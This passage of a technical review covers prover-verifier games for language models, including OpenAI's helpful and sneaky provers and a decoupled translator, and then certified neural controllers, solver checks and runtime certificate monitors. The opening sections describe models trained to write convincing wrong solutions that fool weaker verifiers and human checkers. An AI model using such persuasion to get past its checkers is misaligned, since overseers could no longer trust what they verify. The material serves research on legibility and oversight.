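Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family and worked on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. One model played both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. Training rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The provers' reward therefore depended on the correctness labels, as did the verifier's loss.

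Each round began by training a fresh verifier on labelled solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. Half of each prover's solutions were correct and half were wrong, which avoids the problem in the 99% example. The verifier then stayed fixed while a fresh prover trained against it on a separate set of problems. This resembles a game in which the verifier commits first. In that game, the verifier's best choice would account for the next prover's best reply, but this verifier learned only from past provers.

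Kirchner and colleagues tested each verifier by training new sneaky provers against it with three different rewards. From round 1 onward, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and one with a ten-thousandth of the compute made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused those two failures.

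Kirchner and colleagues also wanted solutions that people could check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Training a model for correctness alone made its solutions harder to judge. OpenAI's summary, *prover verifier games improve legibility*, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors. When models trained with the game, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds and ended about level with their accuracy on the original model's, though the helpful prover solved many more problems. A smaller pilot study, which they describe as potentially flawed, found that the sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot.

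The game also lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80%.

Two of Kirchner and colleagues' variants help separate the effects of the labels from those of the game. One had no roles, and the prover's reward was simply the verifier's score. The verifier still learned from labelled samples of the prover's work, and in later rounds the prover generally needed more steps to find an exploit. Retraining on outside labels can therefore make a verifier more robust even without a prover assigned to deceive it. But the verifier's resistance to the other two attacks improved only sometimes, and a flawed pilot found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

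In the other variant, the reward put the assigned role first. A helpful prover received a fixed penalty for any wrong solution, and a sneaky prover for any correct one. The two soon developed such different styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The verifier's robustness did not rise consistently, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it could score solutions by style, since style and correctness almost always went together. This is the sea-and-sky problem, even though every label was right. Under the reward Kirchner and colleagues preferred, which penalised any solution that scored below average, the two provers were almost indistinguishable by the last round.

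### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee suggest that the loss of accuracy arises because one model has to both find the answer and present it in a form that a weak verifier can check. In their *decoupled* game, they first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work. In its faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns from labels to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

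Their theorem shows that a verifier-leading equilibrium of this game is equivalent to a faithful translator with a sound and complete verifier. Completeness here applies only to correct solutions, so the solver can still make mistakes. In the theorem's version of the game, the faithful translator would get a higher reward by making even those mistakes convincing. The training reward instead penalises it for making wrong answers convincing.

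In the experiments, the solver and translator were based on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier on a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached 22.3% accuracy. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

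The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of its low score. The translator was also trained to copy the solver's answers, so its solutions were bound to be about as accurate as the solver's. The harder question is whether the verifier could tell good solutions from bad, and the only result Kim and Lee report on this is that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first. They ran no test with people.

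### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The theorems describe the equilibria but don't show that gradient descent will find one. Anil and colleagues proved convergence only for a toy problem, in which the prover sees a single bit and can send a special token only if the bit is 1. The token is therefore an unforgeable proof that the bit is 1. The verifier learns to trust it, and the prover then learns to send it whenever possible.

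This proof makes the verifier learn much faster than the prover, whereas the standard gradient method for a game in which the verifier leads requires the prover to learn faster. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that this keeps the prover close to its best reply while the verifier slowly changes. The verifier's update must also account for how that reply would shift, which requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the prover. This is impractical for a large network. Even where it is possible, the method is only known to converge from starting points near an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day used simpler training in their experiments.

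More recent results have the same limits. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) proved that an algorithm for leader-follower games converges to the unique equilibrium. The proof covers policies stored as finite tables, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. It does not cover their language-model version, which is modeled on the algorithm. In their application, no verifier learns during the game, because both players are policies and the preference models they face are fixed. The leader writes answers meant to keep those models in agreement, and the follower writes alternatives meant to make them disagree.

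Training might never settle. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a learning sender that observes a number and reports it to a receiver, who always gives the best reply to the sender's current policy. If both want the same outcome, learning makes the messages informative, even if they carry no information at first. If the sender prefers a higher response than the receiver does, no stable outcome exists. In simulations of this case, the sender kept exaggerating, the receiver kept adjusting, and the meaning of the messages kept changing. The messages still remained highly informative, and both sides did better than in the best conventional equilibrium. The result may not carry over to prover-verifier games, because the sender in this model can't attach a proof and real verifiers don't adapt instantly. It does show that a verifier can be useful even when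 training hasn't converged. But a verifier frozen partway through such a cycle would fit only the messages being sent at that moment.

### Cases the prover never tried

A solver that checks a certificate function searches a whole region of states, but in the prover-verifier game the prover does the searching, and it can miss things. Suppose a verifier would accept one wrong argument that the prover produces once in a billion attempts. That argument has a 99% chance of never appearing in ten million attempts. Unless similar arguments also raise the score, the prover gets no signal leading toward it and the verifier gets no example to learn from. A stronger prover, or the same one used far more often after release, could still find it.

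Freezing the verifier and attacking it, as Anil et al. and Kirchner et al. did, makes such gaps less likely, but both groups acknowledge that a failed attack doesn't rule them out. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) makes the same point about image classifiers, where the ideal guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but an exhaustive search for one isn't feasible with high-dimensional data.

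*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover from those that limit average error over a range of tasks. The experiments with learned verifiers measure error on sampled tasks, against the provers that the researchers trained. Self-Proving Models, an approach that requires soundness against every prover, trains the model to convince a fixed verifier specified by hand. This is possible only for tasks where someone can write down what counts as a proof.

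## Control experiments in which a solver checks the finished pair

The conditions for stability and safety in control can be written down in full, so searching for mistakes doesn't require a trained opponent. Chang and colleagues used a solver for that search and based the training on its answers. Most later work on certified neural controllers follows the same approach.

### The learner and the falsifier

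The method alternates between two programs. The *learner* adjusts a policy and a candidate Lyapunov function V. The *falsifier* is dReal, a solver for inequalities over the real numbers. They take turns as follows:

1. The learner starts from randomly sampled states and changes the policy and V together, by gradient descent, to lower the empirical Lyapunov risk.
2. The falsifier takes the resulting pair and searches the whole domain for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
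3. If it finds any, those states join the training data and the learner resumes.
4. If there are none, the loop stops, and the pair is a valid certificate on that domain.

In the stuck system described earlier, the falsifier would keep returning violations, such as the resting point near 0.55, until training repaired the policy.

No solver can, in general, decide exactly whether inequalities containing sines and neural networks hold, so dReal allows errors in one direction only. It is *delta-complete*, which means that if it reports no violation, there is none, but a state it reports as a violation may only come within a tolerance δ of breaking the condition. With δ = 0.01, for example, it may return a state where dV/dt is −0.005, which is acceptable. Such a false alarm adds one unnecessary training sample. Missing a real violation would be serious, but the theorem behind the algorithm rules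 it out.

Such alarms might never stop close to the goal, which is another reason to leave a ball there unchecked. During training, Chang and colleagues skip states whose squared coordinates add up to less than 0.25, then they repeat the check with a limit of 0.04 or 0.01. A limit of 0.01 corresponds to a radius of 0.1, which is small for their pendulum. But they checked a two-link robot arm only out to a radius of 0.5, so the ball reaches a fifth of the way to the edge.

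Gradient descent seldom finds a good controller from random settings, so the policy starts as a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a classical controller computed for a linear approximation of the motion near the goal. Only V starts at random. Seven years later, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* reports that joint training from a random start still "often fails to converge". To address this, it first trains the neural controller to imitate an LQR, then fits V to that controller, and only then trains the two together. These experiments therefore mostly show what joint training does near a controller that already works, and are weaker evidence about pairs trained from a random start.

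### The first certified regions

For the pendulum, which has two state variables, Chang and colleagues obtained a Lyapunov function V that dReal verified throughout a disc of radius 6. The LQR region was an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1, and the sum-of-squares region measured 1.75 by 1.2. Across their examples, they reported regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR.

The method had more difficulty with larger systems. For the two-link arm, which has four state variables, learning took about 235 times as long as for the pendulum, and falsification about 760 times as long. For the arm and for a ducted fan with six state variables, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after learning had converged, because dReal had numerical problems. Those two results are therefore weaker than proofs of the original conditions.

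### A faster verifier

Many researchers have since replaced dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that had already worked well on large image-recognition networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it proves that a function F is positive throughout a box of states. The verifier bounds each nonlinear step between two linear functions, one never above it and one never below it. It then combines these bounds, working backward from the output to the input, until it has a single linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, and if it is positive, so is F. If not, the verifier splits the box in two and tries again, because linear bounds are tighter over a smaller box.

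The function F(x) = max(0, x) − x/2 + 0.1 has a true minimum of 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. If the verifier uses zero as the lower bound for max(0, x), it can show only that F is at least 0.1 − x/2. This bound drops to −0.4 at x = 1, so the attempt is inconclusive. If the verifier splits the interval at x = 0, F is exactly 0.1 − x/2 on the left half and 0.1 + x/2 on the right. Both are at least 0.1, which completes the proof.

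A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of such pieces at once. But the number of pieces can grow very rapidly as state variables are added, and if the verifier runs out of time, it returns neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Proving less, certifying more

Chang and colleagues required V to decrease everywhere in a fixed domain, then certified the largest level set that fits inside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, argue that this requirement is too strict and makes the certified region too small. The policy has to make V decrease even in parts of the domain outside the certified region.

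Their rule applies to a system that moves in discrete steps. At every state in the box, either V must be at least some level ρ, or V must fall by a fixed fraction at the next step and the system must stay in the box. The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ. Suppose each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9, V = x² + y², and the box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The old approach certifies the largest disc that fits in the box, which is 79% of its area, while the new rule certifies the whole box.

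During training, Yang and colleagues look for violations with *projected gradient descent* rather than a solver. The method starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, while keeping it inside the box. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables, this search always found counterexamples under the fixed-box rule. Under the new rule, they obtained a drone controller that α,β-CROWN verified in 1.1 hours. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 39 seconds for a path-following vehicle.

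They also trained an *observer* together with the policy and V. The observer is a network that estimates the full state from partial measurements, so the proof must cover the estimation errors as well as the true state. This gives four variables for a pendulum controller that measures only the angle, and verification took 94 seconds. A drone with a six-ray distance sensor has eight variables, and verification took 8.9 hours.

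Under the new rule, training can remove a violation by improving the policy at the bad state, but it can also raise V there to ρ or above, which drops the state from the claim. Raising V this way is a harmless form of co-adaptation, because the certified region shrinks along with the claim. Yang and colleagues counter it with a term that rewards the pair for covering chosen states.

### Letting the domain grow

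Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, go further and let the training domain expand. Their first stage rests on a theorem by Zubov that describes the true region of attraction exactly. One version uses the function

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt)

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t after starting at x, the integral runs over all future time, and a and p are positive constants. The integral accumulates the distance from the goal. If the system settles quickly enough, the total is finite and W is below 1. If the system never arrives, the total is infinite and W is 1. A network trained to match W therefore learns where the region ends.

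The learner samples states on both sides of the current boundary. Periodically, it simulates trajectories from inside it and enlarges the training box to contain all the trajectories that reach the goal. A second stage then uses gradient attacks to search for counterexamples and trains on them, before α,β-CROWN does the final check.

Li and colleagues ran their method and earlier ones five times each, with different random seeds. The earlier methods included the one in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024). For four of the systems they formally verified, the table gives the number of successful runs and the mean volume of the certified region.

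| System (state variables) | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 4 of 5; 1.4 | 4 of 5; 20 | 5 of 5; 58 |
| Double integrator (2) | 3 of 5; 18 | 3 of 5; 130 | 5 of 5; 303 |
| Pendulum with a weak motor (2) | 3 of 5; 217 | 2 of 5; 306 | 5 of 5; 1,169 |
| Cart balancing a pole (4) | not run | 1 of 5; 0.9 | 5 of 5; 306 |

The exact ratios deserve some caution because the inventors of one method ran the comparison, and the rival methods worked with discrete-time models and fixed boxes. The failed runs still show that methods with published certificates could fail more often than they succeeded when only the random seed changed.

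On the two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN finished in three or four seconds, while dReal took from about two minutes to eleven hours. On the cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

Formal verification of convergence stopped there. On three systems with six state variables, Li and colleagues report only that strong gradient attacks found no counterexample. The region they give for the planar drone is some 150,000 times larger than in earlier work, but it has only been tested by attack. They did prove a weaker property for this drone, that it never leaves a certain level set if it starts inside, and the proof took 58 hours. On a drone model with twelve state variables, long attacks often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition, although more than a million simulated trajectories all reached the goal.

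### Systems with random disturbances

With random noise, no policy can guarantee that V falls at every step, because a gust can always push the system the wrong way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, keep the loop between learner and verifier but change the certificate. The user chooses a probability p, and training looks for a function V that is never negative and meets three conditions:

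1. V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
2. V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
3. From every state outside the goal set where V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the average value of V after the next step is lower by at least a fixed amount.

For p = 0.95, V must be at least 20 at every unsafe state. A quantity that can't go below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The system therefore avoids these states with at least 95% probability. Since V can't fall by a fixed amount forever, a system that avoids the unsafe states also reaches the goal set.

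The verifier evaluates the third condition on a fine grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the points in between. To bound the average over the noise, it divides the possible disturbances into small cells. Grid points that fail go back into the training data. The approach worked on three nonlinear tasks, but as with any grid, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

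A simpler argument works if the disturbance has a hard limit. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial uses the condition that V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at each step, except that the disturbance can add up to ν. A system that starts with V ≤ ρ then keeps V ≤ ρ, as long as ρ is at least ν/κ and no step leaves the box. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, ρ can be as low as 0.1.

### Cheaper searches in 2026

Two methods from 2026 reduce the work needed to find a certificate. Neither trains a policy, so they also show how hard the search is when only the certificate can change.

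Kranzlmüller and colleagues use a loss that guarantees a valid certificate when it reaches zero. They tested it on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random seeds for each. Every run succeeded, and the average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, succeeded in 70% of runs on a linear system with six variables and 80% on one with eight. The success of Kranzlmüller and colleagues' method depends on choosing suitable settings for each system. When they varied the network and the way they divided the state space, the success rate on one two-variable system ranged from 0% to 90%.

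In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) draw training counterexamples from regions where violations are common, instead of using a gradient attack, which returns isolated states and can miss whole areas of failure. To find these regions, their method labels a large sample of states as good or bad, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the labels, and extracts box-shaped regions from the trees. The trees only guide the search, and the result must still pass a check by a separate solver based on mixed-integer programming.

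Clement and colleagues measured what share of the truly safe states each certificate covered, averaged over three seeds. For a robot arm with six state variables, the new method raised coverage from 49% with gradient attacks to 70% and cut the total time from 7,955 seconds to 1,732. For a small racing car with four variables, the new method took about 29 minutes, while gradient attacks hit the 150-minute time limit. On the cart and pole, the new method cut the time from 8,326 seconds to 1,970, but coverage stayed at about 45%, which Clement and colleagues attribute to the shape of the boxes, which fit curved boundaries poorly.

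Even with a fixed policy, a search can take hours and produce a certificate that covers less than half of the safe region. Long searches and small certified regions are therefore not by themselves evidence that a policy and its certificate have adapted to each other.

### Where the cost of co-adaptation falls

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what the final check adds. When they stopped after the first training stage on the cart and pole, every pair passed a simulation test of whether trajectories from the claimed region converged. But the formal verifier rejected every pair, and gradient attacks found counterexamples in all of them. After both stages, every pair passed all three tests.

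The first-stage policies may well have been good, but their certificates were false, and someone relying on simulation would have accepted them. Because a solver checked the finished pairs, the flaw led to more training instead.

When a solver fully checks the finished pair, co-adaptation normally wastes time or reduces coverage. A run may fail, as four out of five runs of Shi and colleagues' method did on the cart and pole. The search may take a long time. Or the pair may pass but certify only a small region. The fifth run of that method succeeded, but it certified less than 1/300 of the volume that Li and colleagues later reached. Users can see each of these outcomes, whereas a false certificate looks like success.

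The evidence doesn't show how much of the harm comes from co-adaptation, because the comparisons above change several things at once. Measuring this would require training the same certificate against a frozen policy and against a changing one, with the same budget and solver.

Training also shapes the policy to suit the verifier, sometimes on purpose. Yang and colleagues penalise large weights because the verifier can compute tighter bounds for networks whose outputs change slowly with their inputs. The penalty makes a valid proof easier to find without letting a false one pass. It may still favour a more sluggish policy, and the size of the certified region doesn't measure how quickly or smoothly the system reaches its goal.

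### Corrections to earlier results

Some published certificates have turned out to be wrong or incomplete, because of errors in the code and assumptions around the solver.

Yang and colleagues found such an error in the code for *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, by Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023). One of its examples is a simplified aircraft with six state variables, each between −1 and 1. The check should have skipped only states where all six variables are within 0.1 of zero, which make up a millionth of the region. The code used the smallest of the six absolute values instead of the largest, so it skipped every state where any variable was within 0.1 of zero, about 47% of the region. Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues found that the new version couldn't complete training on the aircraft.

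This case comes close to the worry about joint training. Nobody trained the networks to exploit the bug, but training stopped when the pair passed the check as coded, and the same method then failed to find a pair that passed the check as intended. A solver protects against violations only in the region it is set to search.

Li and colleagues dispute a result by Chang and colleagues. In the path-following example, a vehicle must keep its wheels turned to drive around a circle. But the controller in the published code always outputs zero when the vehicle is exactly on course, so the vehicle can't stay on the circle. This means the goal isn't a resting point, and a premise of the stability theorem fails. Li and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is unsound. However, if the conditions hold everywhere outside the excluded ball, and a level set around the ball fits inside the domain, the vehicle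 still ends up near the path, though not on it. Yang and colleagues also mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems for this method beyond two dimensions.

The same premise fails for controllers released with *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2024). In one example, the controller should apply no force at the goal, but Li and colleagues measured an output of 0.37, taking the maximum for that system to be 1.

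Such mistakes are easy to prevent once people know about them. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at the goal from every action, then add the correct output at the goal, so the premise holds for any weights.

A correct proof can also apply to a different system from the one that runs. Clement and colleagues certified their racing car's backup controller on a simplified model that replaced the equations of motion with a neural network and kept the width of the free corridor constant. They then tested the car in a detailed physics simulator with delayed steering and random disturbances. With the certified backup controller alone, the car collided in four of five runs. It had no collisions in five runs when the certificate served as a runtime monitor that could override the planner and brake.

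### Proofs over real numbers, networks in floating point

Another gap is that proofs usually describe a network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on two machines. The verifier may also round its own calculations.

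*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that these differences can invalidate a verifier's claims. Jia and Rinard found small changes to images that altered the answers of image classifiers, even though a verifier had declared the classifiers robust around those images. They also designed networks for which another kind of verifier gave wrong results.

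Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't fully solve the problem, because a verifier can correctly bound a network's real-number output without bounding the output of the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) draw this distinction in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They designed networks that behaved differently depending on where they ran, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

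Both teams deliberately searched for failures, and neither studied a controller trained with its certificate. None of the control experiments described above reports a jointly trained pair that passed its check because of rounding. Such cases are also likely to be rare. Gradient descent treats the network as a nearly smooth function, so its gradients give no useful signal for finding a rounding error. Training stops at the first pair that passes, so repeated checking could select for a rounding error by accident, but Clement and colleagues' solver checked only one to nine candidates per certificate on average. If rounding caused the solver to approve one bad candidate in 10,000, nine attempts would raise the risk to only about one in 1,100. This reasoning does not cover an adversary who designs the network, or a far longer automated search against the same verifier.

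One defence against rounding errors is *sound arithmetic*, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding can't create a false proof. For the proof to cover the deployed network too, the verifier must also allow for every order and precision of operations that the hardware might use, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder to compute.

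A safety margin is a simpler way to account for rounding. In most of these control systems, the policy runs on the machine but the certificate function is used only in the proof, so rounding matters only through small changes to the policy's action. Suppose it changes the action by at most 0.000001, and a unit change in the action changes dV/dt by at most 10. Rounding then changes dV/dt by at most 0.00001, so if the proof shows that dV/dt stays below −0.001, dV/dt is still negative after rounding. No fixed margin can hold all the way to the goal, where dV/dt must be zero, but the proof already excludes a ball of states around the goal. If a runtime monitor evaluates the certificate during operation, its rounding needs a separate margin.

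*Quantised* networks, which calculate with small integers, avoid the problem in another way. Integer sums are exact in any order as long as they stay within range, so a solver can analyse the exact network that will run. However, the policy's action then changes in visible steps, so the policy may be unable to hold the system exactly at the goal. In that case, one can prove only that the system stays close to the goal.

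## Control experiments that test the certificate only on samples or in operation

A solver needs an equation of motion and networks small enough to analyse. Engineers often have neither. They may have only the machine itself, or a simulator they can run but not inspect. They can still train a policy and a certificate function together, but can check the pair only at states they sample or the system visits.

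### Training without an equation of motion

Qin and colleagues designed SABLAS, the method behind the delivery drone, for such systems. The third barrier condition depends on how fast B changes, which cannot be calculated without an equation of motion. One can estimate it by running the simulator for a short time and comparing B before and after. But such a simulator provides no gradients, so the estimate can be used to train the barrier function, though not the policy.

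Qin and colleagues get around this by fitting an approximate model of the motion to simulator data. They then evaluate B at the state

s = s_model + (s_real − s_model)

Here s_real is the simulator's next state, s_model is the model's prediction, and training treats the bracket as a constant. The two model terms cancel, so the loss measures the violation on the simulated system itself. The gradient passes only through the first term, so it comes from the model. An inaccurate model can therefore move the policy in the wrong direction, but the loss still measures any violation at a sampled state.

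They write that the barrier function "holds directly on the original black-box system if the training process converges". Convergence here means zero loss on the sampled states, and the bent V in the stuck system also had zero loss.

### A failing certificate for a mostly safe policy

Yu and colleagues used the SABLAS code to train a drone policy and barrier function on 10,000 sampled states, and then observed 50 simulated flights. The drone stayed out of the unsafe set 93.99% of the time. The barrier function stayed at or above zero 87.03% of the time, and its third condition held only 45.38% of the time. In a second task, the policy steered a ship along a river among 32 others. It kept the ship safe almost 100% of the time, but the barrier function met its conditions significantly less often.

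The ship can sail safely even when the certificate is invalid, because the barrier conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. If they hold everywhere, the ship is safe, but it can also be safe while a badly fitted B rises and falls erratically along its route. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the safe voyages that the certificate was valid, or from the invalid certificate that the policy was dangerous.

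These figures don't show that the two networks had adapted to each other. Co-adaptation should make the certificate look better than the behaviour, and here it looked worse. A simpler explanation is that 10,000 samples are too few for a function that takes the states of nine drones as input. When Yu and colleagues later froze the drone's policy and retrained only the barrier function, both certificate rates improved, so at least part of the problem was in the barrier function. Some of the violations may also be measurement errors, because dB/dt is estimated from observations 0.1 seconds apart, and the possible error grows with that interval and with the steepness of B.

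### Monitoring the certificate in operation

Yu and colleagues built two monitors that watch the policy and the certificate function together. The *certificate monitor* warns when the system enters an unsafe state, when B is negative, or when the third condition fails between one observation and the next. A negative B at a safe state doesn't itself break the barrier conditions, but it means the system is outside the set it should never leave. If the system started inside that set, the third condition must have failed on the way.

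Such a monitor can warn before a crash, unlike one that watches only for unsafe states. It can also detect problems with stability, because a single step on which V rises shows that the Lyapunov function is invalid, whereas no finite trajectory can prove that a system will never settle.

The *predictive monitor* estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state, a state with negative B, or a state where the third condition fails. It assumes that the system can accelerate in any direction up to a fixed limit, and searches for the quickest route to each. The user sets a threshold for each of the three times. In the example runs that Yu and colleagues plot, the estimated time to a negative B reached zero before the estimated time to an unsafe state.

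To repair the drone, they flew it from 1,000 random starting states and retrained both networks on the states that triggered warnings, using the original loss. For comparison, they also retrained the networks on the states collected by a monitor that detects only unsafe states.

| | States collected | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time the third condition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
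| Original pair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, three settings | 146 to 1,000 | 98.67% to 99.09% | 100% | 90.11% to 91.67% |

Even a badly flawed barrier function helped find useful training states. The certificate monitor improved safety more than the monitor for unsafe states alone, while collecting fewer states. One setting of the predictive monitor reached 99.06% with 146 states.

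After the repair, B was non-negative 100% of the time, but the drone was still in the unsafe set 0.87% of the time. If both rates come from the same flights, B was non-negative at practically all of those unsafe states, which breaks the second condition. Before the repair, B was negative 13% of the time and the drone was unsafe 6% of the time, so B could have been negative at every unsafe state the drone visited.

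Retraining made the policy safer, but it also produced a barrier function B that classified the remaining unsafe states as safe. The two certificate rates can't detect this, because a function that is zero everywhere would score 100% on both. Measuring the share of unsafe states at which B is negative would have detected it.

### Why retraining doesn't restore a guarantee

The repair loop ends when the monitor finds no more violations, but each round of retraining changes both networks. The new policy visits states that the old one didn't, and the new barrier function can fail where the old one was correct. A clean result is therefore evidence only if it comes from flights after the last retraining. Even then, 1,000 flights without a warning would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of similar flights would trigger one.

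The repairs left many violations. When Yu and colleagues added a Lyapunov function V to the drone task, they monitored 25,000 flights and retrained on 3,000 violations. V then fell as required 91.32% of the time, up from 83.13%. They say that their method does not guarantee correctness and could in principle make a policy worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend it for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

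### A statistical test that runs during operation

In a system with random disturbances, the condition applies only to the average next value of B, so a single rise proves nothing. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, therefore treat the certificate as a hypothesis and test it while the system runs. Their B is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. If its expected value never rises, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. The null hypothesis is that this condition holds at every step:

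E[B(xₜ₊₁) | everything observed up to time t] ≤ B(xₜ)

The test works like a series of bets that B will rise. The bettor starts with M₀ = 1, and each step multiplies the total by a *betting factor*:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ [B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ)])

The monitor sets the bet size, λₜ, before it receives the next state. The bet can't be negative or exceed 1/B(xₜ), so the total, M, never drops below zero. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected gain. M then obeys the same bound as the certificates for noisy systems, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

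The simplest rule always bets the maximum, 1/B. M then equals the current value of B divided by its starting value. The alarm sounds at B = 0.2 if B starts at 0.01, but not until B = 2 if it starts at 0.1, and the system may already have left the safe set by then.

Cao and colleagues use an adaptive rule that bets more when B has recently been rising and nothing when it has been falling. If B repeatedly climbs from 0.1 to 0.2 and drops back, M never exceeds 2 under the simple rule. Betting the maximum on every climb and nothing on every drop would double M with each climb and take it past 20 on the fifth.

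The test of the monitor used two valid certificates and two invalid ones, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each state. With the valid certificates and a constant threshold of 20, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% on one system and zero on the other. With the invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states on one system and 79% on the other. With the simple betting rule, those shares were only 18% and 24%.

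The monitor still missed many violations. With the default threshold, which starts higher and falls to 20 by the end of the run, the alarm sounded in only about 47% of runs on each system with an invalid certificate. The method limits only false alarms, not missed violations. It also tests only the condition on the expected value, so a constant B would never trigger it. Someone has to check separately that B is at least 1 outside the safe set.

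One of the invalid certificates had been valid for an oscillator until Cao and colleagues added an extra push from step 100 onward. The oscillator never left the safe set, so here too the certificate failed while the behaviour remained safe. The other belonged to a neural policy and barrier function trained on samples. That system left the safe set in 42.88% of runs, and stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 22.69%. They then retrained both networks together on the collected runs. Exits fell to 0.04%, or about 400 in a million runs, and none of the runs triggered the alarm. Because a valid certificate can allow rare exits, neither these exits nor the absence of alarms shows whether the new certificate is valid.

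They also tried the monitor on π0.5, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant sideways force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around the workspace. Stopping the arm when the alarm went off reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19, out of 180 runs with faults. No run without a fault triggered the alarm, although the settings allowed a false-alarm rate of up to about 27% in exchange for earlier warnings. In some of the runs the monitor missed, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm.

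### Repairing the certificate before the policy

Yu and colleagues usually retrained both networks, which makes it hard to tell which one was at fault. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts by repairing only the certificate function, for a system that already has a valid certificate and then meets a new obstacle. The equation of motion is known, so this repair, unlike the others described here, can end in a formal check.

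Their method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves both networks unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it proceeds in stages:

1. It keeps the policy fixed and recalculates only the last layer of the barrier function. B is linear in those weights, so the conditions on a grid of states, with margins to cover the gaps, form a linear program that standard software can solve.
2. If there is no solution, it also adjusts the policy by gradient descent, and solves for the last layer again after each change.
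3. If the second stage runs out of time, it retrains both networks inside the box.

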